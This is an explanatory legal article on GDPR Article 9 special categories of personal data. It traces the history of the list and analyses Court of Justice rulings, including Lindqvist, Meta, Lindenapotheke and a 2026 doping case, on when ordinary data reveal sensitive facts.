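# Special categories of personal data in EU law: how to recognise them and what rules apply

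## Why some personal data have stricter rules

Special categories of personal data, often called sensitive data, are kinds of information about people that European Union law forbids anyone to use unless a listed exception applies. They include data on health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The main rule is in Article 9 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since May 2018.

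Suppose a customer gives a furniture shop her home address when she orders a bed, and mentions in a note to the delivery driver that she has multiple sclerosis. The shop may use the address to deliver the bed because it could not perform the contract otherwise. It may keep the address on the invoice for as long as tax law requires, and it may usually post her a catalogue until she objects. Reasons like these are not enough to let the shop record her diagnosis in her customer file. For that it also needs an exception from Article 9, and the only realistic one for a furniture shop is her explicit consent, which her note to the driver is unlikely to provide.

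### The basic terms and the six lawful bases

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, the "data subject". An identification number, location data or a cookie may be enough to make a person identifiable without a name. Data stripped of names remain personal if someone could use a separate key to link them back to people. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, information about companies or, unless national law provides otherwise, information about the dead.

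Processing covers almost anything done with data, including storing and deleting them. The shop processes the diagnosis as soon as it files it, even if nobody opens the file again. The shop is the controller, meaning the person or body that decides, alone or with others, why and how data are processed. A firm that only hosts the customer database on the shop's behalf is a processor. People who keep an address book for private purposes are exempt. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor how people behave there.

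Every controller needs a lawful basis for what it does with personal data, sensitive or not. Article 6 has six:

- (a) the data subject has consented to one or more specific purposes;
- (b) the controller needs the data to perform a contract with the data subject, or to take steps at her request before signing one;
- (c) a legal obligation requires the controller to process the data;
- (d) someone's life depends on it;
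- (e) the controller needs the data for a task in the public interest or to exercise official authority;
- (f) the controller or a third party has a legitimate interest that makes the processing necessary, and the data subject's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

Processing personal data requires at least one of the legal bases in Article 6(1) of the GDPR. Points (c), legal obligation, and (e), public task, must rest on EU or national law, so private companies mostly rely on consent, contract or legitimate interests. Legitimate interests is the most flexible of these because the company itself weighs its interests against those of the person, before any regulator reviews the decision. It must consider what the person could reasonably expect when the data were collected. Recital 47, in the regulation's preamble, mentions fraud prevention and direct marketing as possible legitimate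 interests. Public authorities cannot use this basis when performing their tasks.

These six lawful bases are the only ones, as the EU's highest court repeated in July 2026 in a dispute over the publication of athletes' doping bans (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Case C-474/24*, 2026). Even with a lawful basis, a controller must follow the principles in Article 5, which apply to all processing. For instance, it must collect data for a stated purpose and take no more than that purpose needs.

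### How Article 9 differs

Article 9(1) of the GDPR bans the processing of data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to uniquely identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 9(2) lifts the ban in ten situations, from explicit consent to scientific research. The lists of categories and exceptions are both exhaustive.

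Because the list is closed, whether data belong to a special category does not depend on how private the person considers them. Salary, debts and private quarrels are ordinary personal data as long as they reveal nothing on the list, even if the person would hate to see them published. A bout of flu is special category data even if the person has told the whole office about it. Criminal convictions are not on the list, but under Article 10 controllers may process them only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards.

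Article 6 has much the same form as Article 9, since it also makes any processing outside its list unlawful, but Article 9's exceptions are narrower. Article 9(2) has no equivalent of legitimate interests or ordinary contracts; the only contract it mentions is one with a health professional. Five of the ten exceptions (employment and social protection, substantial public interest, health care, public health, and research or archives) depend wholly or mainly on an EU or national law. In those fields, a legislature has already weighed the interests that Article 6(1)(f) leaves the company to weigh. Even explicit consent can be insufficient, because a member state may provide by law that the data subject cannot lift the ban. In its doping case, the Court of Justice added that courts must interpret all the exceptions strictly.

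According to recital 51 of the GDPR, the ordinary conditions for lawful processing also apply to special category data, so a shop that wants to record a diagnosis needs both a legal basis from Article 6 and an exception from Article 9. It may also have to check national law, because Article 9(4) lets member states add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data.

Police and prosecutors follow a separate law, Directive (EU) 2016/680, which has its own restriction on the same categories. The EU's own institutions follow Regulation (EU) 2018/1725. *Special categories of personal data*, a guide from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, cites Article 10 of that regulation as the parallel to Article 9 of the GDPR.

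### The list from 1981 to 2016

European lawmakers disagreed early on about whether to list sensitive categories of data. In *Revisiting Sensitive Data*, a review for the Council of Europe, Simitis (1999) recalls that French legislators wanted to prohibit the use of certain data, while Norwegians tried to grade data by sensitivity. Germany and Austria rejected abstract categories and looked at the context in which someone used the data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, recommended the concept of sensitive data in its 1980 privacy guidelines but named no categories, because it doubted that any set would apply everywhere. In *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data*, Quinn and Malgieri (2022) report that Sweden and the German state of Hesse had already put the concept into law by then. The Hesse example does not fit easily with Simitis's account of German resistance.

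The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, set out a binding international list of such data in its *Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, usually called Convention 108. The treaty opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in October 1985, after France, West Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden had ratified it. Article 6 lets states allow automatic processing of the listed data only if "domestic law provides appropriate safeguards", so it is not an outright ban. Each state works out the safeguards for itself.

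The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) accepts that the risk of harm generally depends much more on how people use data than on what the data contain. It makes an exception for categories that all member states considered especially sensitive, where processing was in itself likely to encroach on people's rights. Each country could add other categories, such as trade union membership, which was considered a privacy risk in itself in some countries and sensitive elsewhere only when closely tied to politics or religion. Simitis attributes its omission from the common list to the Scandinavian states, which thought it unnecessary where collective bargaining worked well. Those who wanted it on the list answered that union members still suffered discrimination.

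The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), the GDPR's predecessor, required member states to treat sensitive data as a separate class, as supporters of that approach had wanted. Germany and Austria, which had long not done so, had to change their practice. Article 8 also replaced the flexible condition in the Council of Europe's Convention 108 with a prohibition and a set of exceptions.

A directive, however, only obliges member states to pass laws of their own, and those laws diverged. Some countries added genetic data, for example. Quinn and Malgieri point out that these differences caused difficulties for researchers and companies that needed sensitive data from several countries at once. National lists had never been uniform. Simitis found from replies to a Council of Europe questionnaire that Iceland and Norway listed data on drug or alcohol addiction, Greece and Switzerland listed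 social security data, and Portugal and Estonia had given up special protection for data on property and finances. He concluded that the additions reflected the problems of particular societies. By contrast, he thought that by 1999 no list could leave out genetic data and be taken seriously, though drafters had hardly noticed them when they wrote the first lists.

When the European Commission prepared to replace the directive, it asked the national data protection authorities, which then met as the Article 29 Working Party (2011), for advice. The authorities voted on three options. They could keep the general ban and a closed list, perhaps with changes to the entries. They could let member states add categories and write a general definition that took context into account. Or they could drop the ban and allow processing under specific safeguards, as Convention 108 does. A narrow majority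 chose to keep the closed list. The GDPR kept the ban and the closed list, and added genetic data, biometric data and sexual orientation. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. The table compares the three instruments.

| | 1981 | 1995 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | racial | racial or ethnic | racial or ethnic |
| Political opinions | yes | yes | yes |
| Beliefs | religious or other | religious or philosophical | religious or philosophical |
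| Trade union membership | not named | yes | yes |
| Health | yes | yes | yes |
| Sex life | yes | yes | yes |
| Sexual orientation | not named | not named | yes |
| Genetic data | not named | not named | yes |
| Biometric data | not named | not named | for unique identification |
| Criminal convictions | same article, same condition | separate rule | separate rule |
| Effect | safeguards required in national law | ban with exceptions, through national laws | ban with exceptions, directly applicable |

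### The reason for the list

In recital 51 of the GDPR, the EU legislature explained that the listed data are "by their nature" especially sensitive in relation to fundamental rights, and that the context in which they are processed could put those rights at significant risk. Because this reasoning relies on both nature and context, it leaves the old disagreement between the French and German approaches largely unresolved. The legislature added that its use of the term "racial origin" does not mean the Union accepts theories that there are separate human races.

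Discrimination is the risk that lawmakers name most often. Quinn and Malgieri cite United Nations guidelines from 1990, which justified special treatment of such data because they were likely to lead to "unlawful or arbitrary discrimination". Recital 71 of the GDPR warns of discriminatory effects from automated decisions about people. The Council of Europe, in explaining its modernised version of Convention 108, also mentioned injury to dignity or physical integrity, intrusion into a person's most intimate sphere, and damage to the presumption of innocence.

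Quinn and Malgieri also find a justification in human rights law that does not depend on proof of later harm. In *Z v. Finland*, the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, referred to the need for special legal protection of health data. Quinn and Malgieri infer from this that a single general regime for all personal data would not satisfy the right to private life. If they are right, the EU could change the list of special categories but could not treat health data like any other data.

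The worry about discrimination goes back to the Second World War. Speaking to TIME, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, traced the European approach to the Nazis, who "systematically abused private data to identify Jews and other minority groups". *Privacy Law and History* (2013), from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, also connects the Nazi regime's search for members of disfavoured groups with the privacy laws of post-war West Germany.

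This history explains well why Europeans fear files on religion and descent, but it explains the list itself less well, because Germany, which had the most direct reason to remember, resisted listing categories until the 1995 Directive required it to. Simitis links the core of the list to those in international human rights conventions, which forbid discrimination on grounds such as race, religion and political opinion. Health data traditionally had their own rules.

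### Who decides what the rules mean

National authorities and courts apply the GDPR in individual cases, and the Court of Justice settles its meaning. A national judge who is unsure how to interpret a provision may suspend the case and send questions to the Court of Justice under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A court whose judgments cannot be appealed must in principle do so. The Court of Justice answers the questions, and the national court then decides the case.

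The doping case followed this route. In October 2021 four athletes asked Austria's anti-doping bodies to take their names and sports off the internet. The bodies refused, the Austrian data protection authority rejected the athletes' complaints, and the athletes sued. In June 2024 the Federal Administrative Court referred seven questions to the Court of Justice, including whether information about a doping violation and the resulting ban is "data concerning health". The Commission and five governments, among others, submitted their views. An Advocate General, who advises the judges, gave an opinion in September 2025, and fifteen judges ruled in July 2026. They explained when such a notice can count as health data and left it to the Austrian court to check whether these notices did, so nearly five years after their request the athletes still had no final decision. A preliminary ruling binds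 the court that asked, and in practice courts and regulators throughout the Union follow it.

Controllers who cannot wait that long turn to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018. Through the Board, national data protection authorities agree common guidelines. These do not bind courts or companies, and the Court of Justice can take a different view. They still matter in practice because the same authorities investigate complaints and impose fines, so a company that departs from the guidelines should be able to justify doing so. The Board can also make binding decisions in some situations, chiefly when national authorities disagree about a cross-border case. It addresses those decisions to the authorities concerned.

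## Checking whether data fall in a listed category

Whether data fall under Article 9 of the GDPR depends partly on the wording of Article 9(1), which differs between categories. The article uses "revealing" for data on origin, politics, beliefs and union membership, but "concerning" for data on health, sex life and sexual orientation. It covers all genetic data, but biometric data only when someone processes them to identify a person uniquely.

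Taken literally, "concerning" is narrower than "revealing". A prescription concerns the patient's health because health is its subject. A payslip is about money, but in Germany, where employers withhold church tax, it can reveal that the employee belongs to a church. The difference between the two words is smaller than it looks, because the definition of health data in Article 4(15) also uses "reveal". The wording alone does not settle how much inference is allowed before data no longer fall in a listed category, and the Court of Justice has had to rule on that separately.

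### Origin, opinions, beliefs and union membership

The GDPR has no definitions for these four categories, so controllers start from the ordinary meaning of the words.

**Racial or ethnic origin.** An applicant who ticks "Roma" on a diversity form reveals her ethnic origin. Nationality is a legal status that people of many origins share, so the nationality field in a hotel's guest register is normally ordinary personal data. Country of birth is more likely to fall in this category, especially when a controller collects it to sort people by descent.

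**Political opinions.** A party's membership list clearly falls in this category, as does a canvasser's note that a household will vote Green. An electoral register marked to show who has voted is a borderline case. Usually it shows only that someone voted, but if one side has called for a boycott of a referendum, whether someone voted may be enough to reveal their opinion.

**Religious or philosophical beliefs.** This category covers the church tax entry on a payslip. It also covers a conscientious objector's statement that he is a pacifist, because the belief need not be religious. A caterer's note that a guest eats vegan food is harder to place, since the guest may have an allergy, a conviction or just a preference. If the caterer writes down the reason, an allergy would be health data and a conviction probably a philosophical belief.

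**Trade union membership.** An employer who deducts union dues from wages holds special category data on everyone who pays that way. A list of staff who joined a strike is less clearly special category data, because employees can often strike without being members. The category covers only membership, so an employee's opinion of unions falls outside it, although it may count as a political opinion.

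### Genetic data

Under Article 4(13), genetic data relate to a person's inherited or acquired genetic characteristics and give unique information about their physiology or health. They result "in particular" from the analysis of a biological sample. Recital 34 mentions analysis of chromosomes, DNA or RNA, or any other analysis that yields equivalent information. A laboratory report on a person's hereditary breast cancer mutation clearly qualifies.

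A paternity test is a harder case. The laboratory compares markers chosen because they differ between people, and these may reveal almost nothing about anyone's health. Recital 34 omits the condition about physiology or health, which supports including the test result, but recitals are not binding and only help to interpret the articles. It is safer for the laboratory to treat the result as genetic data.

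If a doctor notes that a patient's mother had Huntington's disease, which is hereditary, the note is probably not genetic data, because nobody has analysed a sample. It is still health data about the patient, since recital 35 of the GDPR includes disease risk in health data.

### Biometric data and the photograph

Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, data are biometric if they result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. The definition includes facial images and fingerprints as examples. The journal article *Facial images as a unique biometric identifier in EU law* adds handwritten signatures and a person's way of walking as examples of behavioural characteristics.

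Suppose a company prints an employee's portrait in its anniversary album. The portrait is personal data because people can recognise her, so the company needs a lawful basis under Article 6. It does not need an Article 9 exception. Under Recital 51, photographs should not "systematically" be treated as special category data, because they count as biometric data only after technical processing that allows someone to identify or authenticate a person.

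A year later the company loads the same file into a face-recognition system at its front door. The software finds the face, measures it and turns the measurements into a string of numbers called a template. When the employee arrives, a camera produces a fresh template and the software compares the two. For this the company does need an Article 9 exception, although the portrait itself has not changed. The copy in the album remains ordinary data. (The word "systematically" leaves room for photographs that belong on the list for another reason, such as one that shows her in a hospital bed.)

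Article 9(1) covers biometric data only when they are processed to uniquely identify a person, so the purpose of a camera system can decide whether its data fall in the category. Out-Law News, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes two examples from the EDPB's guidelines on video surveillance. A shop that adjusts its advertisements to customers' age and gender is not processing biometric data if its system only classifies people and makes no templates to identify them. If the system recognises returning visitors and tracks them, it is a method of biometric identification, even if the shop does not know their names. In a summary of its guidelines, the EDPB (2026) treats facial recognition on surveillance cameras as processing of sensitive data. The EU's AI Act also bans some systems that only classify people, including some that use biometric data to infer traits such as race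 or religion.

It is less clear whether Article 9 covers checking an identity that someone has already claimed, as when an employee holds up a badge at a door and the camera compares her face with only one stored template. Article 9(1) mentions identifying a person, not confirming an identity. But the definition of biometric data includes data that "confirm" identification, and recital 51 mentions authentication, so a company would take a considerable risk by treating such a door as outside Article 9.

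### Health data and the injured foot

Data concerning health, under Article 4(15), relate to a person's physical or mental health and reveal something about its state. A hospital discharge letter is a clear example. The definition includes information about the provision of health care, so a clinic's appointment reminder can count even if it names no illness. Recital 35 extends the definition to past, present and future health, to the number a health service assigns to a patient, and to information from any source, including a medical device.

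The breadth of the category goes back to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Lindqvist* (2003), a case under the 1995 Directive. Bodil Lindqvist, who taught the faith in a Swedish parish, set up web pages in late 1998 for parishioners preparing for confirmation. On them she described herself and 18 parish colleagues, in some cases giving telephone numbers or family circumstances. She also mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds.

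Lindqvist had not asked her colleagues or told them about the pages, and she took the pages down once she learned that some colleagues objected. A prosecutor still charged her, among other things, with processing sensitive data without authorisation, namely the remarks about the foot and the half-time work. The district court fined her 4,000 kronor, about €450, and she appealed. The appeal court sent seven questions to the Court of Justice, and in the fourth it asked whether the remark about the foot was health data.

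The Court of Justice held that a reference to a colleague's injury was data concerning health. It said this expression "must be given a wide interpretation" in view of the directive's purpose, and includes all aspects of a person's health, physical and mental. The Court did not ask whether the injury was serious or whether the colleague minded. Lindqvist had argued that publishing trivial or well-known details did not significantly breach anyone's private life. The Court left the Swedish courts to balance her freedom of expression against her colleagues' rights, but that balance did not affect whether the data concerned health.

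The judges considered the foot injury and the half-time work together, so they did not decide whether "on sick leave", with no diagnosis, would by itself count as health data. But they read the category broadly, and recital 35 now covers any information about a person's health status, so an employer seems unlikely to succeed in arguing that it does not.

Health data is a broad category, but it has limits. According to *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026), a summary of the July 2026 ruling by the regulatory news service MLex, doping data are not necessarily health data. This makes sense because the public learns nothing about an athlete's body from a notice of a ban for missing several tests, while a notice that names a prescription medicine may point to an illness.

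### Sex life and sexual orientation

The GDPR does not define "sex life" or "sexual orientation" either. A clinic's record of a patient's sexual partners concerns his sex life, and a dating profile in which a man writes that he is looking for men concerns his sexual orientation. The "M" or "F" on a form records only a person's sex, which is not a listed category.

Gender identity is a borderline case because Article 9 does not mention it. An employer that records a trans employee's change of first name could argue that the change concerns neither her sex life nor her sexual orientation. If the file also refers to medical treatment, it contains health data. Marital status is usually ordinary data, but a spouse's first name may let a reader deduce someone's sexual orientation.

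### Sensitive data that are not on the list

Account numbers, card payments, salary and debts are ordinary personal data. A bank can therefore screen payments for fraud on the basis of legitimate interests, without explicit consent or a special law, as long as the payments do not reveal information in a listed category. A donation to a church, for example, might reveal religious beliefs.

Location data and private messages are not special categories under the GDPR, which mentions location data only as one of the things that can identify a person. Both have some protection under Directive 2002/58 on privacy in electronic communications, which requires member states to ensure that communications are confidential and restricts what telecoms companies may do with customers' location data.

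National identification numbers are not on the list, but the 1995 Directive covered them in the same article as the special categories and required member states to set conditions for their use. The GDPR moved them to Article 87, which lets member states decide whether to set such conditions.

A date of birth is also ordinary data, even when the person is a child, but the GDPR gives children extra protection. When an online service for children relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for anyone under 16. Member states may reduce this limit to as low as 13. A company that relies on legitimate interests must take particular care if the person is a child.

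Data that are not on the Article 9 list can still have strong protection. Latvia required the names, identification numbers, addresses and shareholdings of everyone who owned shares in a public limited company to be available online, where unidentified users could download them in bulk. None of this information was on the list. Seventeen minority shareholders complained to the country's Constitutional Court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. According to the press release *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all shareholders* (2026), the Court found in September 2026 that such unconditional access is incompatible with EU law, even where it serves a recognised public interest such as preventing money laundering. A state could, for example, require users to show a legitimate interest first.

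### Criminal convictions and offences

Data on crime may be processed only under official control or under a law that authorises the processing and provides safeguards (Article 10). The processing also needs a lawful basis. Only an official authority may control a comprehensive register of convictions. Unlike Article 9, Article 10 makes no exception for explicit consent, so an employer needs a law that permits it to see applicants' criminal records, even if every applicant agrees.

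The hard part is telling what counts as an offence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-439/19* (2021) arose from another Latvian register. Latvia's road safety authority recorded drivers' penalty points for breaking traffic rules, and anyone who supplied a driver's national identification number could obtain them without giving a reason. It also passed the data to companies that resold them. A driver known as B challenged the law. Latvia's parliament defended it as a deterrent to bad driving. The national data protection authority replied that accidents had fallen, but nobody had shown that public access had contributed.

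Latvian law classes traffic offences as administrative, not criminal, so it was doubtful whether Article 10 of the GDPR applied. The Court of Justice first accepted that the article covers only criminal offences. During drafting, the European Parliament had proposed adding "administrative sanctions", but the final text omitted the phrase.

But the judges did not let Latvia's classification decide the matter, since data about the same speeding offence would then get more protection in one country than in another. They applied three criteria from earlier case law: how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe a penalty the offender risks. On the second, they found that points and the accompanying fines are meant to punish the driver, not just to repair damage. On the third, they noted that only fairly serious offences lead to points, that points usually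 come on top of another penalty, and that enough of them can lead to a driving ban. Traffic offences that can lead to points are therefore "offences" under Article 10.

The Court also pointed to the purpose of the rule. Access to data about offences can stigmatise a person, because the data relate to behaviour that society disapproves of. The road safety authority was an official body, but it had no control over what recipients did with the data, so the law needed safeguards for drivers. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a state to require an authority to disclose penalty points to people who do not have to show a specific interest in them.

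Not every sanction meets the three criteria. A small administrative fine that carries no points may well fail them, and MLex's summary of the doping judgment notes that doping data are not always criminal data. Where Article 10 does apply, a company cannot easily escape it by calling itself a publisher. In July 2026 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a firm that sells access to Swedish criminal judgments. PPC Land's *CJEU blocks Sweden's GDPR exemption, reviving SEK 300,000 damages claim* (2026) reports the Court's findings that selling such access is not in itself publishing and that a member state cannot use its constitution to deprive people of their remedies under the GDPR.

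## Deciding whether ordinary data reveal a sensitive fact

People can often work out from ordinary data, such as a name or a shopping order, that someone is ill, gay or religious. In *Lindqvist* the parish web page mentioned an injury outright, but since 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled in four cases where a reader could learn the sensitive fact only by combining two pieces of information.

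### A spouse's name

To prevent corruption, Lithuania requires people in public service to declare their private interests. Under the law in force in 2018, the declaration named the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. It also listed gifts worth more than €150, transactions above €3,000 and relatives who might cause a conflict of interest. The Chief Official Ethics Commission had to publish most of this information on its website for many officials and for heads of bodies that received public money. The legislature had tried to keep sensitive data off the internet. Declarants did not list their political parties or trade unions, and the Commission could not publish "special personal data", but it did publish the spouse's name.

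A man whom the Court calls OT ran a publicly funded environmental organisation and filed no declaration. In February 2018 the Commission found that he had broken the law. OT sued, arguing that he held no public powers and that publication would intrude on his private life and that of anyone he had to name. The Vilnius court noticed that a declaration could reveal that two people of the same sex were living together. It asked the Court of Justice whether publishing such data amounts to processing special category data.

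In *Case C-184/20* (2022), the CJEU accepted that the published data were not inherently sensitive (paragraph 119). It then asked whether data fall under Article 9 if they can reveal someone's sexual orientation "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" (paragraph 120).

Article 9(1) uses the word "concerning" for sexual orientation. The Court read it as broadly as "revealing", although it suggests a more direct link (paragraph 123), because the definition of "data concerning health" itself uses "reveal" (paragraph 124). It added that the rule is meant to give people strong protection against especially serious intrusions, and that leaving out indirect disclosure would make the protection less effective (paragraphs 125 to 127). Publishing data that are liable to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly is therefore processing of special category data.

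The argument from purpose is stronger than the argument from the definition of health data. A hostile neighbour who reads two men's names in a declaration learns as much as if the declaration had stated their orientation. The argument from the definition of health data uses the definition of one category to interpret another, and it gives no effect to the legislature's choice of two different words.

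The reasoning also applies to opposite-sex couples. A declaration in which a man names his wife reveals something about his orientation, and Article 9 covers every orientation. Anyone who publishes the names of couples therefore has to consider Article 9. The Commission could avoid the problem by publishing the interests of "a spouse" without the name, an option the Court raised when discussing the ordinary rules on lawfulness (paragraph 96).

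The Vilnius court had also asked about political views and trade union membership. The Court's formal answer mentioned only sexual orientation and was limited to publication on a public authority's website, but the next case removed both limits.

### Visits to websites and apps

Facebook's operator, Meta Platforms Ireland, collected data about its users' activity on other companies' websites and apps through cookies and built-in tools such as the "Like" button. It linked these data to the users' Facebook accounts and used them, among other things, to personalise advertising. In February 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided that Meta's terms of use abused its market power, partly because they did not comply with the GDPR. Meta challenged the decision, and the German court asked whether Meta was processing special category data when a user visited a site related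 to one of the listed categories, such as the site of a political party, and perhaps registered or ordered something there.

In July 2023 the Court of Justice answered that the operator is processing special category data if the processing allows someone to learn a fact in a listed category (paragraph 73), whether about the user or anyone else (paragraph 68). It does not matter whether the fact is correct or whether the operator was trying to learn it (paragraph 69). The Court explained that processing such data creates significant risks for people, so Article 9 forbids it whatever the stated purpose (paragraph 70).

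The Court left it to the German court to decide whether Meta's data, alone or once linked to Facebook accounts, "actually allow" someone to learn a sensitive fact. It added that a visit may be enough in certain cases, even if the user types nothing (paragraph 72). The legal scholar Barczentewicz, in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2*, objected that the Court gave little guidance on which visits reveal such facts. The objection is fair, because someone who opens a party's manifesto may be a supporter, a journalist or an opponent, and the Court did not explain how to tell when such a visit reveals the person's views.

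Paragraph 89 extends the ban to mixed datasets. If a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and cannot separate them at the time of collection, even one sensitive item makes processing the whole set prohibited, unless an Article 9 exception applies. For example, if a log of a thousand page views includes one booking at a fertility clinic, and the company could not filter out the booking during collection, it needs an exception for all thousand entries.

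Data can count as sensitive because of what can be deduced from them, so this rule covers far more datasets than it would if only explicit statements counted. A controller that can separate the items as it collects them has a good argument that only the sensitive ones need an exception. That argument might fail, because the Court used the words "in particular" when it referred to data collected as an inseparable block, which suggests that this was an example, not a condition.

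### Medicines without a prescription

A German pharmacist, ND, used the trade name Lindenapotheke to sell medicines on Amazon that German law reserved for pharmacies but that did not require a prescription. Customers entered their name, a delivery address and the details of the product. A competitor, DR, sued under unfair competition law, arguing that ND was processing health data without the customers' explicit consent. The appeal court agreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was less sure, because people also buy such medicines for others, whom the seller may be unable to identify. It asked whether the order data were health data even if it was only probable, not certain, that the medicine was for the customer.

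In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU held that medicine orders were health data. It used the test from the Lithuanian case, though the English text says "collation" instead of "comparison" (paragraph 83). An order connects a medicine and the conditions it treats to a person identified by name or address, so a reader can draw conclusions about that person's health (paragraph 84). The Advocate General had taken the opposite view, as Bird & Bird's commentary *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes.

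The Court refused to narrow this result by type of medicine or by whether the medicine requires a prescription (paragraph 89). It also held that "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine is for the customer is enough (paragraph 90). Even if the medicine is for someone else, that person may be identifiable, for instance because the parcel goes to their home or the customer mentions them in the order (paragraph 91).

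Pharmacies can still sell online after the ruling. The Court noted that a seller may rely on the customer's explicit consent or on the exception for health care, if it meets the conditions (paragraphs 92 and 93). The Court also held that member states may let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR, so a company that misjudges whether its data are sensitive may face a claim from a rival as well as a complaint from a customer.

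It is hard to tell how far this ruling extends. An order for painkillers counts as health data about somebody even if nobody in the buyer's home is ill. The Court based its reasoning on the product's therapeutic use, so the ruling does not automatically cover soap or vitamin drinks. Plasters and pregnancy tests are harder to classify because they are not medicines but are obviously connected with the user's body.

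### Doping bans

In the doping dispute that four athletes brought in Austria, the national agency, NADA Austria, kept an online table with each athlete's name and sport, the rule broken, the penalty and its dates. The ÖADR, the committee that decides doping cases at first instance, issued press releases that also named the prohibited substance. Austrian law required both bodies to publish the reasons for a ban in a way that allowed no conclusions about the athlete's health. The Austrian court was particularly unsure how to classify notices that named the substance.

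Advocate General Dean Spielmann had warned that publication risks violating athletes' privacy unless the authorities keep the information to a minimum, starting with the type of substance, according to *EU Advocate General*, Il Sole 24 Ore's newspaper report on his opinion.

In its July 2026 judgment the Court of Justice began with the test from *Lindenapotheke*. Data about a doping sanction are health data if a reader can learn something from them, even indirectly, about the athlete's past, current or future health (paragraph 64). It then applied the test in four stages:

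- A notice can meet the test only if it mentions the name or category of the substance or method. Without that, nothing in the notice links the offence to the athlete's health, in principle (paragraph 65).
- The name of a substance found in the athlete's body is "generally insufficient" by itself (paragraph 66).
- The name or category may be enough once a reader combines it with other information (paragraph 67). The Court's example is an athlete who takes a banned substance because of a specific medical condition but has not applied for permission to use it as treatment (paragraph 68).
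- The Austrian court must check, in light of all the circumstances, whether the ÖADR's press releases revealed anything about health (paragraph 69).

The Court answered in paragraph 73 that a specific violation and the resulting ban are in principle not health data, unless the notice names the substance or its category and a reader can combine this with other information to learn about the athlete's health. In that case, the committee needs an Article 9 exception. The Court suggested the one for laws that serve a substantial public interest, provided that the Austrian law meets its conditions (paragraphs 70 to 72).

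NADA's table names no substance, so it falls outside Article 9 as far as health is concerned. Publishing it still seriously interferes with athletes' private lives, because it stigmatises them before an unlimited audience and copies may survive after the agency deletes the original (paragraph 96). In its press release, *The online publication of the names of professional athletes who have infringed* (2026), the Court stressed that it must be possible to weigh the interests at stake before publication.

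### Whether the doping ruling limits the earlier cases

ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), from a Dutch legal consultancy, presents the judgment as clarifying when doping information counts as health data. The judgment's text supports this reading, because the Court repeated the broad formula from *Lindenapotheke* almost word for word (paragraphs 58 to 60), gave no reason to depart from it and kept the phrase "even indirectly" in its answer.

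An Amazon order for hay fever tablets is health data, but the name of a drug found in an athlete's body usually is not. This is surprising at first, because the drug was certainly in the athlete's body, while the customer may be buying the tablets for a neighbour.

The two results are consistent if one separates whether the data point to a health condition from whose condition it is. In *Lindenapotheke* the Court assumed that a medicine points to the condition it treats, and its remark about probability concerned only who would take the tablets. In the doping case the athlete's identity was certain, but the link to a condition was weak because athletes usually take banned substances to perform better, not because they are ill. The Court did not explicitly give this explanation, but it fits paragraph 68, where the substance becomes revealing because the athlete takes it for a medical condition.

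On this reading, the judgment applies the existing test but also shows a limit that did not matter in the earlier cases. Recital 35 of the GDPR counts information "derived from the testing or examination of a body part or bodily substance" as health data. A positive doping test closely matches that description, yet the Court, which quoted the recital, treated the name of the detected substance as generally insufficient. So a fact about someone's body is health data only if it also reveals something about the state of that person's health. The Court applied the same reasoning to future health, even though some doping products can cause lasting harm.

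Controllers can use the doping judgment to argue that a deduction is too weak to make data sensitive. The argument must rest on what the data allow readers to conclude in the circumstances, because the Court did not reopen its rulings on good intentions and mistaken inferences. The judgment may considerably help a company that publishes the reason for a disciplinary sanction, but it does not help one that stores customers' medicine orders.

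### The test in four steps

Together the four judgments give a controller the following questions to ask about any record:

1. **What do the data state on their face?** If the record itself states a listed fact, such as a diagnosis, Article 9 applies and the controller can stop here. If not, the data may still be sensitive indirectly (paragraphs 119 and 120 of the Lithuanian judgment).
2. **What can someone combine them with?** This includes other entries in the record, a linked account and common knowledge, such as what a medicine is for (paragraph 72 of the *Meta* judgment, paragraphs 84 and 91 of *Lindenapotheke* and paragraph 67 of the doping judgment).
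3. **Does comparison or deduction lead to a listed fact?** A fact that is merely stigmatising, such as a ban in the doping table, is not enough (paragraphs 64 to 66 of that judgment).
4. **Does the fact concern an identifiable person?** It need not be the person who supplied the data. A relative whom the customer names in an order is enough (paragraphs 86 and 91 of *Lindenapotheke*).

If the third and fourth answers are yes, the controller needs an Article 9 exception.

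Companies often raise points at this stage that the Court has already dismissed. The table lists each point with the paragraph in which the Court dismissed it.

| What makes no difference | Where the Court ruled on it |
|---|---|
| The inference is wrong | *Meta*, 69; *Lindenapotheke*, 87 |
| The controller was not trying to learn the sensitive fact | *Meta*, 69; *Lindenapotheke*, 87 |
| The stated purpose has nothing to do with the sensitive fact | *Meta*, 70; *Lindenapotheke*, 87 |
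| The fact concerns someone other than the user or customer | *Meta*, 68; *Lindenapotheke*, 86 and 88 |
| The medicine needs no prescription | *Lindenapotheke*, 89 |
| It is not certain that the medicine is for the customer | *Lindenapotheke*, 90 |
| Article 9(1) has "concerning" and not "revealing" for the category | Lithuanian case, 124 |

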